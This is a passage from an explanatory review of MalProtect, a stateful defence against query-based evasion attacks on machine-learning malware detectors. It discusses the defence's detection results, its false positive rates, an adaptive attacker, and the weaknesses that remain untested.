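| Stateful Detection | 69.9% | 50.3% | 37.5% |
| MalProtect, best result | 6% | 5% | 13% |

The figures without monitoring are peak values, so comparing against them somewhat overstates the improvement, but MalProtect still did far better than the other methods. It usually detected an attack within about two queries on DREBIN and six on the other datasets. Evasion never rose much above 20% for any of the six detectors, which suggests that MalProtect provided most of the protection whether or not the detector behind it was a switching defence.

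In tests with the adversarially trained network, MalProtect's false positive rate stayed close to that of the detector behind it. PRADA's was much higher on nearly all the datasets, so its fairly low evasion rate on SLEIPNIR may come partly from labelling too many files as malware.

### Is MalProtect recognising attacks or unusual files?

The most influential of the six scores compares a file's reconstruction error with the training data and does not use earlier queries. The scores based on similarity to earlier files had less influence, so MalProtect may work largely by recognising files that look unusual. The attacks in these tests made this easier because they added random, sometimes very large, batches of features. An attack that made fewer and more realistic changes would be a harder test.

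Recognising unusual files can stop a finished sample that arrives only once, but it could also cause false alarms as software changes. The false positive rates don't reflect this problem, because Rashid and Such again split their data at random instead of by date.

Many people using a mail service receive the same attachment, and new versions of a program often resemble old ones. These files would produce similarity scores like those of repeated queries. The test files were all different, so the results don't show how MalProtect would handle ordinary duplicates.

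Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knew how MalProtect worked. This attacker added fewer features at each step and removed others, so that successive files looked less alike and less unusual. Evasion didn't rise significantly and sometimes fell, probably because the attacker removed benign features that were helping to fool the detector.

That test is encouraging but limited. It covered only the Android datasets and one detector, the adversarially trained network. The attacker also followed a fixed procedure instead of searching for changes that would satisfy all six scores. Someone with full knowledge of MalProtect could build a copy and run that search privately. The study didn't test MalProtect against an attack as closely tailored to its weaknesses as the ones that defeated ADP.

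An attacker could also wait between queries until earlier ones drop out of the history. Rashid and Such acknowledge this but consider it less practical, partly because the attacker would need to know the length of the history. But on a service that receives a million files a day, a history of 10,000 files covers only about 14 minutes, so an attacker could send one query a day. The scores that don't depend on earlier files might still reveal the attack.

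A longer history would take more computation because MalProtect's processing time per file grows in proportion to the number of files in its history. With 10,000 files, it needed up to 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per file. A history covering a full day on that service would take 40 to 60 seconds per file without faster hardware or a better search method.

There doesn't appear to be a published independent test of MalProtect. McFadden and colleagues' attack would be a good one to try first, because it needs only a few queries and bases its changes on real pieces of code. The test should also include duplicate files and recent benign apps, to show how many false alarms MalProtect would raise in ordinary use.
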